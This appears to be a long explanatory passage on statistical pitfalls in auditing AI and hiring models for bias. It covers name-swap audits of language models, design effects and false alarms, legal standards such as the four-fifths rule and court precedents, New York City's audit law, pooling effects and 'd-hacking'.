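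Overlapping training sets can distort the estimated uncertainty of ordinary cross-validation, but they don't by themselves make the procedure unreliable. Each person affects the result twice, once as a test case and again by helping to train the models that are tested on everyone else. The variation between folds mainly reflects the first effect. If single records have little influence on the model, a t-test over one round of folds may be close to correct. Repeating the procedure with new splits is much riskier, because it averages out the noise from splitting but doesn't reduce the sampling variance. A researcher who counts each repetition as new data can make any gap significant by adding enough repetitions.

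The correction would not be enough for Joshi's study, because the variance it adjusts was too small to begin with. With a single round of 250 folds, it makes the standard error only 1.4 times as large, which would still leave a t of 79.

Researchers who need cross-validation because their dataset is small can collect each person's test-fold prediction and then resample people to estimate the standard error. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) did this in a study of Parkinson's disease, keeping each resampled patient's records together. The standard error then depends on the number of patients rather than the number of folds. It still leaves out the variation from retraining, and it describes a collection of models that may not include the one in use. An auditor of a deployed model can avoid both problems by testing that model on people whose data were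 not used to develop it.

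## Experiments on language models with names swapped

The gaps in COMPAS scores were hard to interpret because black and white defendants also differed in age, criminal record and reoffending rate. A **correspondence audit** removes such differences by submitting applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and comparing the answers. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 study described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

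The method suits language models even better than it suits employers, who would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so the auditor can submit one résumé under every name. Answers are also cheap. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use language models to write the résumés too, because companies retrain their screening software too often for handmade audits to keep up.

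### Counting answers instead of names

Auditors can easily collect many answers from a language model, but with only a few names, they can mistake differences between individual names for racial bias. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether to interview an applicant, using five black-sounding and five white-sounding names, and collects 1,000 answers for each name. Across all possible names, the rate of yes answers is 50% for both groups, so the true gap is zero. But names are also associated with age, social class and region, so suppose the rate for individual names varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

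An auditor who treats the 5,000 answers in each group as independent gets a standard error for the gap of

√(0.5 × 0.5/5,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/5,000) = 0.01, or 1 point.

This leaves out the luck of which five names the auditor picked. If the model happens to like three of them, it will still like them after another 1,000 answers. The real standard error is

√(0.05²/5 + 0.05²/5 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

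The auditor declares a disparity when the gap reaches 1.96 points, which is only 0.6 real standard errors, so 55% of audits of this fair model end in a false alarm. Collecting more answers raises the false alarm rate, because the auditor's standard error shrinks while the real one hardly changes.

| Answers per name | Standard error from counting answers | Real standard error | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
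|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 points | 10.4 points | 6% |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 4.5 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 3.3 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.2 points | 85% |

Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a **design effect**. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of answers per name and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between names. In the example ρ is 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01, so the design effect is about 11, and 5,000 answers give only as much information as about 455 independent ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting repeated answers separately leaves the estimate unchanged but lowers the p-value.

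The auditor can correct this by averaging the answers for each name and comparing the ten averages. A more precise result requires more names. With 50 names per group and 100 answers per name, the total number of answers stays the same, but the real standard error falls from 3.3 to 1.4 points.

The same reasoning applies to résumés, medical cases and prompts, and to the models themselves if the claim is about language models in general. With few units, even formulas designed for grouped data can understate the uncertainty. *GYROval* puts the false-alarm rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% when a study has only 11 to 20 models.

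Whether the names in an audit count as a sample depends on the claim. An auditor who only wants to know how a model treats ten particular names can use the number of answers as the sample size. But drawing conclusions about black and white applicants in general also requires treating the names as a sample, because other names might have produced different results.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided false alarms in an audit with 1.9 billion data points. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentences, and asked 16 models to classify each sentence, for example as describing good or bad leadership. The right answer depends only on the rest of the sentence, so the name should make no difference. For each sentence, they measured how many standard deviations a name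 moved the model's answer from the average over all names.

The politicians alone account for 784 million of these scores. Before testing, the researchers averaged the roughly 800,000 scores for each politician into one number. If they had split the 784 million scores evenly between two groups and treated each score as independent, a difference of 0.00014 standard deviations would have been statistically significant.

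Large disparities by ideology and sex remained. Left-wing and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, while right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. That gap is almost as large as the standard deviation between politicians, and with hundreds of politicians on each side, it is about 12 standard errors from zero. Women scored higher than men by a similar margin. The two gaps are partly confounded because women make up 26% of the politicians left of center in the dataset and 14% of those right of center. Real politicians also have reputations, unlike fictitious applicants, so the audit can't isolate the effect of ideology or sex.

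Elbouanani and colleagues also report that larger models are more biased, with a p-value below 0.01. Their test treats politicians, countries and companies as the units of analysis. A test of a general claim about model size should use models as the units, and the study included only 16.

### An audit with its main test fixed in advance

Audits of language models differ on which groups the models favor. A benchmark by Lukk suggested that question format might explain the differences. When models allocated charitable aid, they favored minority claimants if they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them if they ranked requests side by side.

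Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they took 12 applications without names and presented each under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. The audit took 40,726 requests, including all checks and extensions. The main analysis allowed for variation between names, applications and ranked sets rather than treating every answer as independent.

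The primary test, which the researchers chose before collecting data, was whether the difference in hiring between black and white applicants reversed between ratings and rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This is no evidence of a reversal, but the interval includes one as large as in the aid study.

They also planned 36 comparisons: black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in three fields and three formats. None survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at the 5% level. Without the correction, some would have counted as findings. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Chance alone would produce about two such results in 36 tests of fair models. But both differences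 are in the same direction as the one in the aid study and about half its size, and four of the five models showed the hiring difference, so a small real advantage is quite possible. In the yes/no hiring decisions, the gap was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2).

### Placebos and planted disparities

Experiments that ask models to rank applications need to disguise the name swap. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names from different racial groups, the models gave all four the same rank every time. These ties provide no information about racial bias, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The researchers therefore tested for bias with sets of four applications of different quality, and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

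A **placebo comparison** keeps this design but takes all four names from the same race and sex and divides them into made-up groups. Any significant disparity between these groups is a false alarm, so the share of significant results across many placebo comparisons estimates the false-alarm rate of the whole design, including its prompts, names and statistical model. Vohra and Ravikiran don't report this rate for their rankings.

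They did find a different false alarm with their placebos. When they asked the models to pick the purpose of each request from a list, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised rankings and 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic contrast. Without the placebos, the 70% would have suggested that the disguise had failed. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, the two figures fell to 2% and 5%.

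Yashwant and colleagues checked nine measures on ten versions of a set of résumés, including a neutral version with no demographic cue. One of their borderline findings concerned the neutral version, so demographic bias can't have caused it.

A **planted disparity** checks for the opposite error. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them:

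| Planted disparity (standard deviations) | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones. The ranking penalty in the aid study was about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, so this part of the audit could easily have missed it.

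### What the audit could rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran added equivalence tests to check whether the differences were small. They took the margins, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, from the aid study.

| Judgment | Smallest disparity detectable with 80% power | Disparity in the aid study | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
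| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring, first 150 sets | 0.251 positions | 0.067 positions | No |
| Ranking, hiring, all 750 sets | 0.074 positions | 0.067 positions | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 positions | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 positions | No |

The hiring rankings were inconclusive at first, so the researchers collected 600 more sets. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result, and testing the data twice raises the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence. But the final p-value was 0.013, which would pass even at 2.5%, half the usual level and the simplest correction for two tests. The combined data rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for black applicants in hiring. The aid study found its ranking penalty for Asian claimants, so this bound doesn't rule out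 the same penalty for Asian applicants. In lending and triage, a ranking penalty of the published size remains possible.

An application's position in the list had a larger estimated effect than any demographic cue. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could still be due to chance. The demographic figure is also the largest of twelve noisy estimates, so it is probably too high, just as summaries of the worst gap overstate disparity. The rotation kept list position from distorting the comparison between groups, but position could distort it for an employer who submits applicants in a fixed order.

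In an extra experiment in the same study, a significance test correctly ruled out chance as the cause of a racial gap, but the gap came from differences in the applications rather than the names. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the hiring ratings, and black applicants then appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations (about 0.42 points) lower than white ones, more than six standard errors from zero. Because of a scheduling mistake, the black-sounding names had ended up on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white-sounding names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to almost zero.

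### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews tested language models for bias in pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. American doctors have treated pain less thoroughly in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in white patients, and models trained on medical texts could have learned to do the same. The audit covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each configuration rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe opioids. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name, and compared every other identity with a white man in the same case.

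The researchers began with six cases and later added 50 written by a clinician. Six are too few for a test that treats each case as one observation. If identity makes no difference, each case is equally likely to differ in either direction, so the chance that all six differ in the same direction is 2/2⁶, or 3.1%. That is the lowest p-value the test can give, however many answers the auditor collects, and it is not significant after correcting for seven identities. The added cases therefore provide nearly all the evidence.

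None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a less strict correction covering only the seven identities within one configuration, outcome and type of cue. All six favored black patients, by 0.15 to 0.17 points on the pain scale or about 10 percentage points in opioid offers.

The number of these findings is what chance would produce. The 50 cases gave 102 families of seven comparisons, and at the 5% level up to about five families would contain a false alarm if no model had any bias. The six findings came from five families. Chance explains their shared direction less easily. With race stated, 15 of 17 configurations rated black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients', by a median of 0.03 points. But the models answered the same cases and probably learned from similar data, so the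 15 results are not independent confirmations.

For the pain ratings, Young and Matthews could rule out any difference larger than about a quarter of a point in the 50 cases. They were less certain about opioid offers, the decision that affects patients most, where the smallest margin that covered every difference was 16 percentage points. They cite a study of emergency departments in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The audit can't rule out a gap that large for some of the models.

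In the study's first six cases, the model Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but the size of the gap depended on which of two names the white man had. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker as its only white man could have reported a consistent bias across seven groups, because all seven comparisons would have relied on his unusually low ratings. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may itself be noise.

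Models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Ministral 3 gave a different pain rating in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. Across the larger study, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point. An audit that reports only how often answers change when the name changes will therefore count a lot of randomness as bias.

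A pilot version failed in another way because it stated the patient's own pain rating, which the models copied in 61% to 100% of answers. It would have shown almost no disparity in any model, however biased the model was.

### Audits that find disparities

Gao and colleagues found racial gaps in hiring. They showed 14 models about 6,000 real job postings, each with four pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Each model decided separately whether to call back each candidate in the 24,024 pairs.

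Most pairs received the same answer twice, so they contain no information about a gap. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different answers and checks whether they favor one group more often than chance would explain. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points, nearly 14 standard errors from zero. This is about the same as in a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where distinctively black names lowered the contact rate from human employers by 2.1 points.

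None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white candidates. After a Bonferroni correction for 14 models, seven significantly favored black candidates, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and the other six showed no significant racial gap. GPT-3.5 favored men, while most newer models favored women, by as much as 5.8 points.

The standard errors account for repeated use of the same posting but not of the same name. Suppose each group had 40 names, and callback rates varied between names with a standard deviation of 1 point. This would add about 0.22 points of uncertainty to every gap. The results for GPT-3.5 and for the models with gaps above 1 point would still pass the Bonferroni limit easily, but gaps of 0.6 or 0.7 points would not. The real variation between names may be much smaller, since names within a group hardly differed in Vohra and Ravikiran's data. Gao and colleagues could check this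 by reanalyzing their answers by name.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups. The models answered either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version. Hundreds of different names represented each group, so a few odd names can't explain the result.

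However, the versions also differed in wording. They described men as "decisive" and leading technical work, and women as "empathetic" and managing people. When Keita and colleagues separated the cues on 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, but a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The wording came from a pool of ten adjectives, four leadership roles and three sentences for each gender, so conclusions about gendered language in general rest on a small sample of phrases.

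### Whether the audits conflict

Most of these results are compatible, because the audits tested different models on different decisions. A model can recommend men and women for callbacks equally often and still suggest a higher salary for men. GPT-3.5's preference for white names is weak evidence of how models released three years later behave.

Both large hiring audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favored black candidates by 1.04 points, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in yes/no decisions averaged over five models. If the other four models had no gap, Qwen's gap would raise that average by only 0.2 points, at the edge of Vohra and Ravikiran's interval. Gao and colleagues could also detect smaller gaps in a single model because they used thousands of job postings, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 applications.

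An average can also hide disparities that cancel out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favored non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language and penalized them when it emphasized cultural fit. An auditor who averaged results across both kinds of advertisement could miss the gap within each kind.

The hiring and pain audits also cover only a model's decisions about people other than its user. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues point out that a model could pass these audits and still give some of its users worse medical or career advice based on their names or how they write. Advice has no single error rate, so an auditor can measure its length, vocabulary, tone and content in dozens of ways, and some of these measures will differ between groups by chance. Abeliuk and colleagues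 therefore want auditors to choose their measures before they see the answers.

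## Courts, regulators and mandated audits

American courts and federal agencies had to distinguish real disparities from chance long before employers used models to screen applicants. By the late 1970s they had two standards, one for the size of a gap and one for its statistical significance. Both apply to **selection rates**, the share of a group's applicants who pass a test or get a job, rather than to error rates.

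The legal standards come mainly from the doctrine of **disparate impact**, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful even if the employer never meant to discriminate. Raghavan and Kim describe three steps in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The plaintiff first presents evidence, usually statistical, that a practice screens out one group disproportionately. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The statistics therefore help a court decide whether the employer has to justify the practice, but they don't establish discrimination.

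### The four-fifths rule and the two-or-three rule

The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the EEOC's 2024 text of the Guidelines, the agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of **adverse impact**. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.75, and the agencies expect the employer to show that the test is valid for the job.

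The same paragraph of the Guidelines qualifies the rule. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The paragraph does not name a significance level. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. So an employer can't count on escaping scrutiny by supplying less data, as a company can in many statistical audits.

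The courts' yardstick comes from two Supreme Court cases of 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years, the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

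Three standard deviations is a much stricter standard than two. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time, and of more than three about 0.3% of the time.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the parties disputed the comparison group. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were black. If the relevant labor market included the city, 15.4% of qualified teachers were black, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which labor market was correct, a question that a significance test could not settle.

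Courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as a legal test. In 1988 the Supreme Court called it no more than a rule of thumb. As Raghavan and Kim explain, judges now use tests such as Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test, with significance cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of black police officers and cadets had passed a drug test, and more than 99% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was far above four-fifths, but the appeals court held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of the case.

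### How often each standard is wrong

Suppose 50 people from one group and 200 from another apply for a job, and the true selection rate is 30% for both. The four-fifths rule will still indicate adverse impact about 35% of the time (19% against the smaller group and 16% against the larger one). If the employer selects 60 of the 200, equal rates would mean selecting 15 of the 50, and selecting 11 would break the rule.

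The table compares the standards in this case and two others. Each cell gives the chance that the standard indicates a disparity.

| Standard | 50 and 200 applicants, true rates 30% and 30% | 50 and 200 applicants, true rates 20% and 30% | 100,000 applicants in each group, true rates 29% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio below four-fifths | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| More than two standard deviations | 5% | 26% | over 99% |
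| More than three standard deviations | 0.3% | 4% | 97% |
| Ratio below four-fifths and more than two standard deviations | 5% | 26% | 0% |

With small applicant pools, the four-fifths rule detects most real disparities but raises false alarms in a third of fair hiring rounds. With very large pools, a significance test will almost always detect a one-point gap, which few people would consider serious. Flagging an employer only when both tests find a disparity avoids both kinds of false alarm, but real disparities in small pools are then as hard to detect as with the significance test alone.

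The rule's result also depends on how selective the employer is. With the same 50 and 200 applicants and no true gap, the rule would indicate adverse impact almost three quarters of the time if the employer selected 5% of each group, and less than 1% of the time if it selected 80%. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a gap of half a percentage point. The second passes with a gap of 17 points, even though it rejects black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones.

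Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem of sample size with two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from 10. Both firms break the four-fifths rule, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have shown adverse impact against men under the same rule. Raghavan and Kim call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, and it is, but at 1.6 standard deviations it would not be significant at the 5% level either.

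### Building a model to pass

Software developers often treat the four-fifths rule as a definition of fairness. Raghavan and Kim report that some developers test a finished model for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. This may reduce real disparities, or it may only make the first step of a lawsuit harder for a plaintiff.

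A passing ratio is weak evidence of how the model will affect applicants if the employer uses it differently from the auditor. Most hiring models produce scores, and the ratio depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve, but one group's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes 60% of the higher-scoring group passes 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer's cut-off for interviews passes only 5% of the higher-scoring group, it passes 2.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.58.

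An audit's result also depends on the test data. A developer worried about one group's selection rate can raise it without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of that group to the data. Even an honest developer can only guess who will apply, and a model that selects two groups equally in New York may not do so in Atlanta. For software that searches a database and recommends ten candidates to a recruiter, the applicant pool could be everyone in the database, everyone in the same industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and each choice gives a different ratio.

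Selection rates also don't measure whether the model's predictions are correct, so a model that picks applicants at random would pass. Raghavan and Kim therefore want pre-release audits to compare accuracy between groups too, since developers know the outcomes for people in their training data. But they see an advantage in comparing selection rates when those outcomes are biased. If past managers gave women unfairly low performance reviews, a model that reproduces the reviews will look accurate for both sexes, while a comparison of selection rates can still reveal the disparity.

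### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an **impact ratio**. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of people who score above the median as the selection rate. In the bell-curve example above, with groups of equal size, the rates would be about 55% and 45%. The published ratio would be 0.82, even if the employer interviewed only the very highest scorers.

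The city sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test or confidence interval. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it might be sued over that figure under another law.

The rules let the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The summary must still give that category's selection rate and number of applicants, with a reason for the exclusion. But sampling noise depends on the number of people in a category rather than their share of the total. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, the auditor must report the ratio for a category of 25, although its selection rate has a standard error of about 9 points when the true rate is 30%. In an audit of a million, the auditor may omit the ratio for a category of 19,000, whose selection rate has a standard error of 0.3 points at the same true rate.

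Dividing by the highest rate adds to the problem. Suppose a tool has a true selection rate of 30% for each of ten categories, with 100 applicants in each. Chance alone will typically push the highest observed rate to about 37% and the lowest to about 23%, a ratio of 0.62. In nearly every audit of this fair tool, at least one category would fall below four-fifths of the highest rate. The federal rule also divides by the highest rate, so it has the same weakness when an employer applies it to many groups.

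### What pooling hid in four million applications

New York's audits can also miss disparities. An auditor may use data that a vendor has collected from several employers, and the city's example appears to merge all of it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much merging can conceal. The study used about 4.2 million applications, made from 2018 to 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games.

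In the researchers' pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the black and white rates, was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion.

A small example shows how this can happen:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
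|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | black applicants ahead |

The finance model recommends black applicants far less often than white ones, but most black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends 70% of each group.

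Bommasani and colleagues assessed each job separately, following federal guidance. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below four-fifths and the gap was at least 1.96 standard errors in a two-proportion z-test. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at the 5% level because they were testing hundreds of positions. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

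| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The positions that remained after the correction had received 26% of all applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these groups as often as the most favored group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact.

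The significance test was somewhat too lenient because it compared each group with whichever group had the highest observed rate. With three possible comparison groups, a nominal 5% test can raise a false alarm for a given group up to 7.5% of the time. At that rate, about 58 of the 772 positions tested for black applicants would be false alarms, well below the 136 flagged before the correction, so chance can't explain the overall result. For Hispanic applicants, chance could account for all 46 positions flagged before the correction.

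Meeting both conditions also does not show that a position's true ratio is below four-fifths. If a model recommends 45% of 200 black applicants and 58% of 600 white ones, the ratio is 0.78 and the gap is 3.2 standard errors, so the position meets both conditions. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.66 to 0.92. To show that the true ratio is below 0.8, an auditor would have to test against that tolerance, as for a single gap.

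About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their totals to be too low, since they count fewer affected people and can test fewer positions. The ratios could also be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

Correcting for multiple tests makes sense for a claim about the vendor's models as a whole. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers. An agency that picks the worst cases from a list of 772 will still pick some that look bad only by chance, so it should confirm them on later applicants.

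The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

### D-hacking

One vendor tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, yet some of the models still had an adverse impact on applicants. A model can look fair on one sample and not on the next, so a company that tries enough models will find one that looks fair. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this **discrimination hacking**, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until a result becomes significant. In d-hacking, a company tries different models, and potentially different datasets and measures, until a disparity disappears. It can do this deliberately or by accident.

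Suppose a company trains 20 models, each with a true gap of 10 points, and measures each on its own random sample with a standard error of 4 points. The smallest of the 20 observed gaps will be about 2.5 points on average. If the company reports only that one, an auditor will see a gap that is not statistically significant.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 points, while the others averaged 9 to 11. But in its best split, its gap was 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's. A company could have reported only that split and presented logistic regression as the fairest type of model.

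German credit data showed a similar reversal, where the gap for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 in its best division. This is weaker evidence about which model was worst, because all four averages were between 8.1 and 9.2 points. The reported accuracies also suggest test sets of only 200 people, so much of each gap could be noise.

In another experiment, researchers trained and tested models on income data from one set of people, then applied them to data from another. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, had the smallest gap on the first set, at 3.3 points. On the second, its gap was 11.5 points, larger than that of two of the other three models, and more data from the first set would not have revealed this.

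An ordinary significance test doesn't protect against d-hacking, because the company wants a result that is not significant. An equivalence test, which requires the company to show that the gap is small, is better, but a company can still pass by trying repeatedly. If 20 models all have gaps exactly at the margin and the company tests each on an independent sample at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

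Black and colleagues propose that companies register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Registration stops a company from changing the measure or the groups after seeing the results, and the documentation shows how many models it tried. They also want companies to check fairness on hypothetical populations and to give users a tool for testing the model on their own data. Plaintiffs already have to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and Black and colleagues think a company that claims its model is fair should meet a similar standard.

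Companies can still compare models, and Raghavan and Kim point out that the law gives employers a reason to look for one that is equally accurate but less discriminatory. A company can search as much as it likes if it then tests the chosen model once on fresh data. A company that writes its own test plan could still specify a flattering sample, so someone else should choose the sample. A regulator would struggle to keep one sample for everyone, because a tool that scores video interviews needs different data from one that scores questionnaires.

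### Which error does more harm

An audit's significance level depends on which mistake the auditor most wants to avoid, and statisticians disagree about which is worse. Cherian and Candès call a false flag "less consequential than false certification of fairness" and therefore allow some share of flags to be wrong. Tang and colleagues think the answer depends on the audit's purpose. Formally declaring a violation requires strong evidence because a mistake can have serious regulatory and organizational consequences. When the auditor is looking for early signs of trouble, missing a real disparity may be worse than giving an unnecessary warning.

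The two papers disagree less than they seem to, partly because they use "certify" for opposite findings. Cherian and Candès certify that a model is acceptable for a group, while Tang and colleagues certify that it is not. Both teams want strong evidence before an auditor certifies anything. They differ on flags, because Cherian and Candès treat a flag as a low-stakes prompt for further investigation, and Tang and colleagues consider cases where it amounts to an accusation.

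When an audit wrongly flags a hiring model as biased, the employer pays for lawyers and a study of whether its hiring test predicts job performance, and the vendor may lose customers. When an audit wrongly clears a biased model, the harm falls mainly on rejected applicants, who rarely know how the model treated anyone else and so have little chance of discovering the mistake. Employers and vendors commission most private audits, so the people who choose the auditor usually have more to lose from a false alarm than from a missed disparity.

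The significance level could depend on what follows a flag. If a flag only leads an agency to request more data, a screen that wrongly flags a third of small employers may be tolerable. A finding that leads to a penalty needs a much stricter test, on new data. The first step of a disparate impact case falls between the two. The employer can still justify its practice at the second step, which is an argument for a more lenient standard than two standard deviations. But Raghavan and Kim stress that reaching the second step is already expensive, and that employers will change their practices to avoid it.

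### The law at the end of 2026

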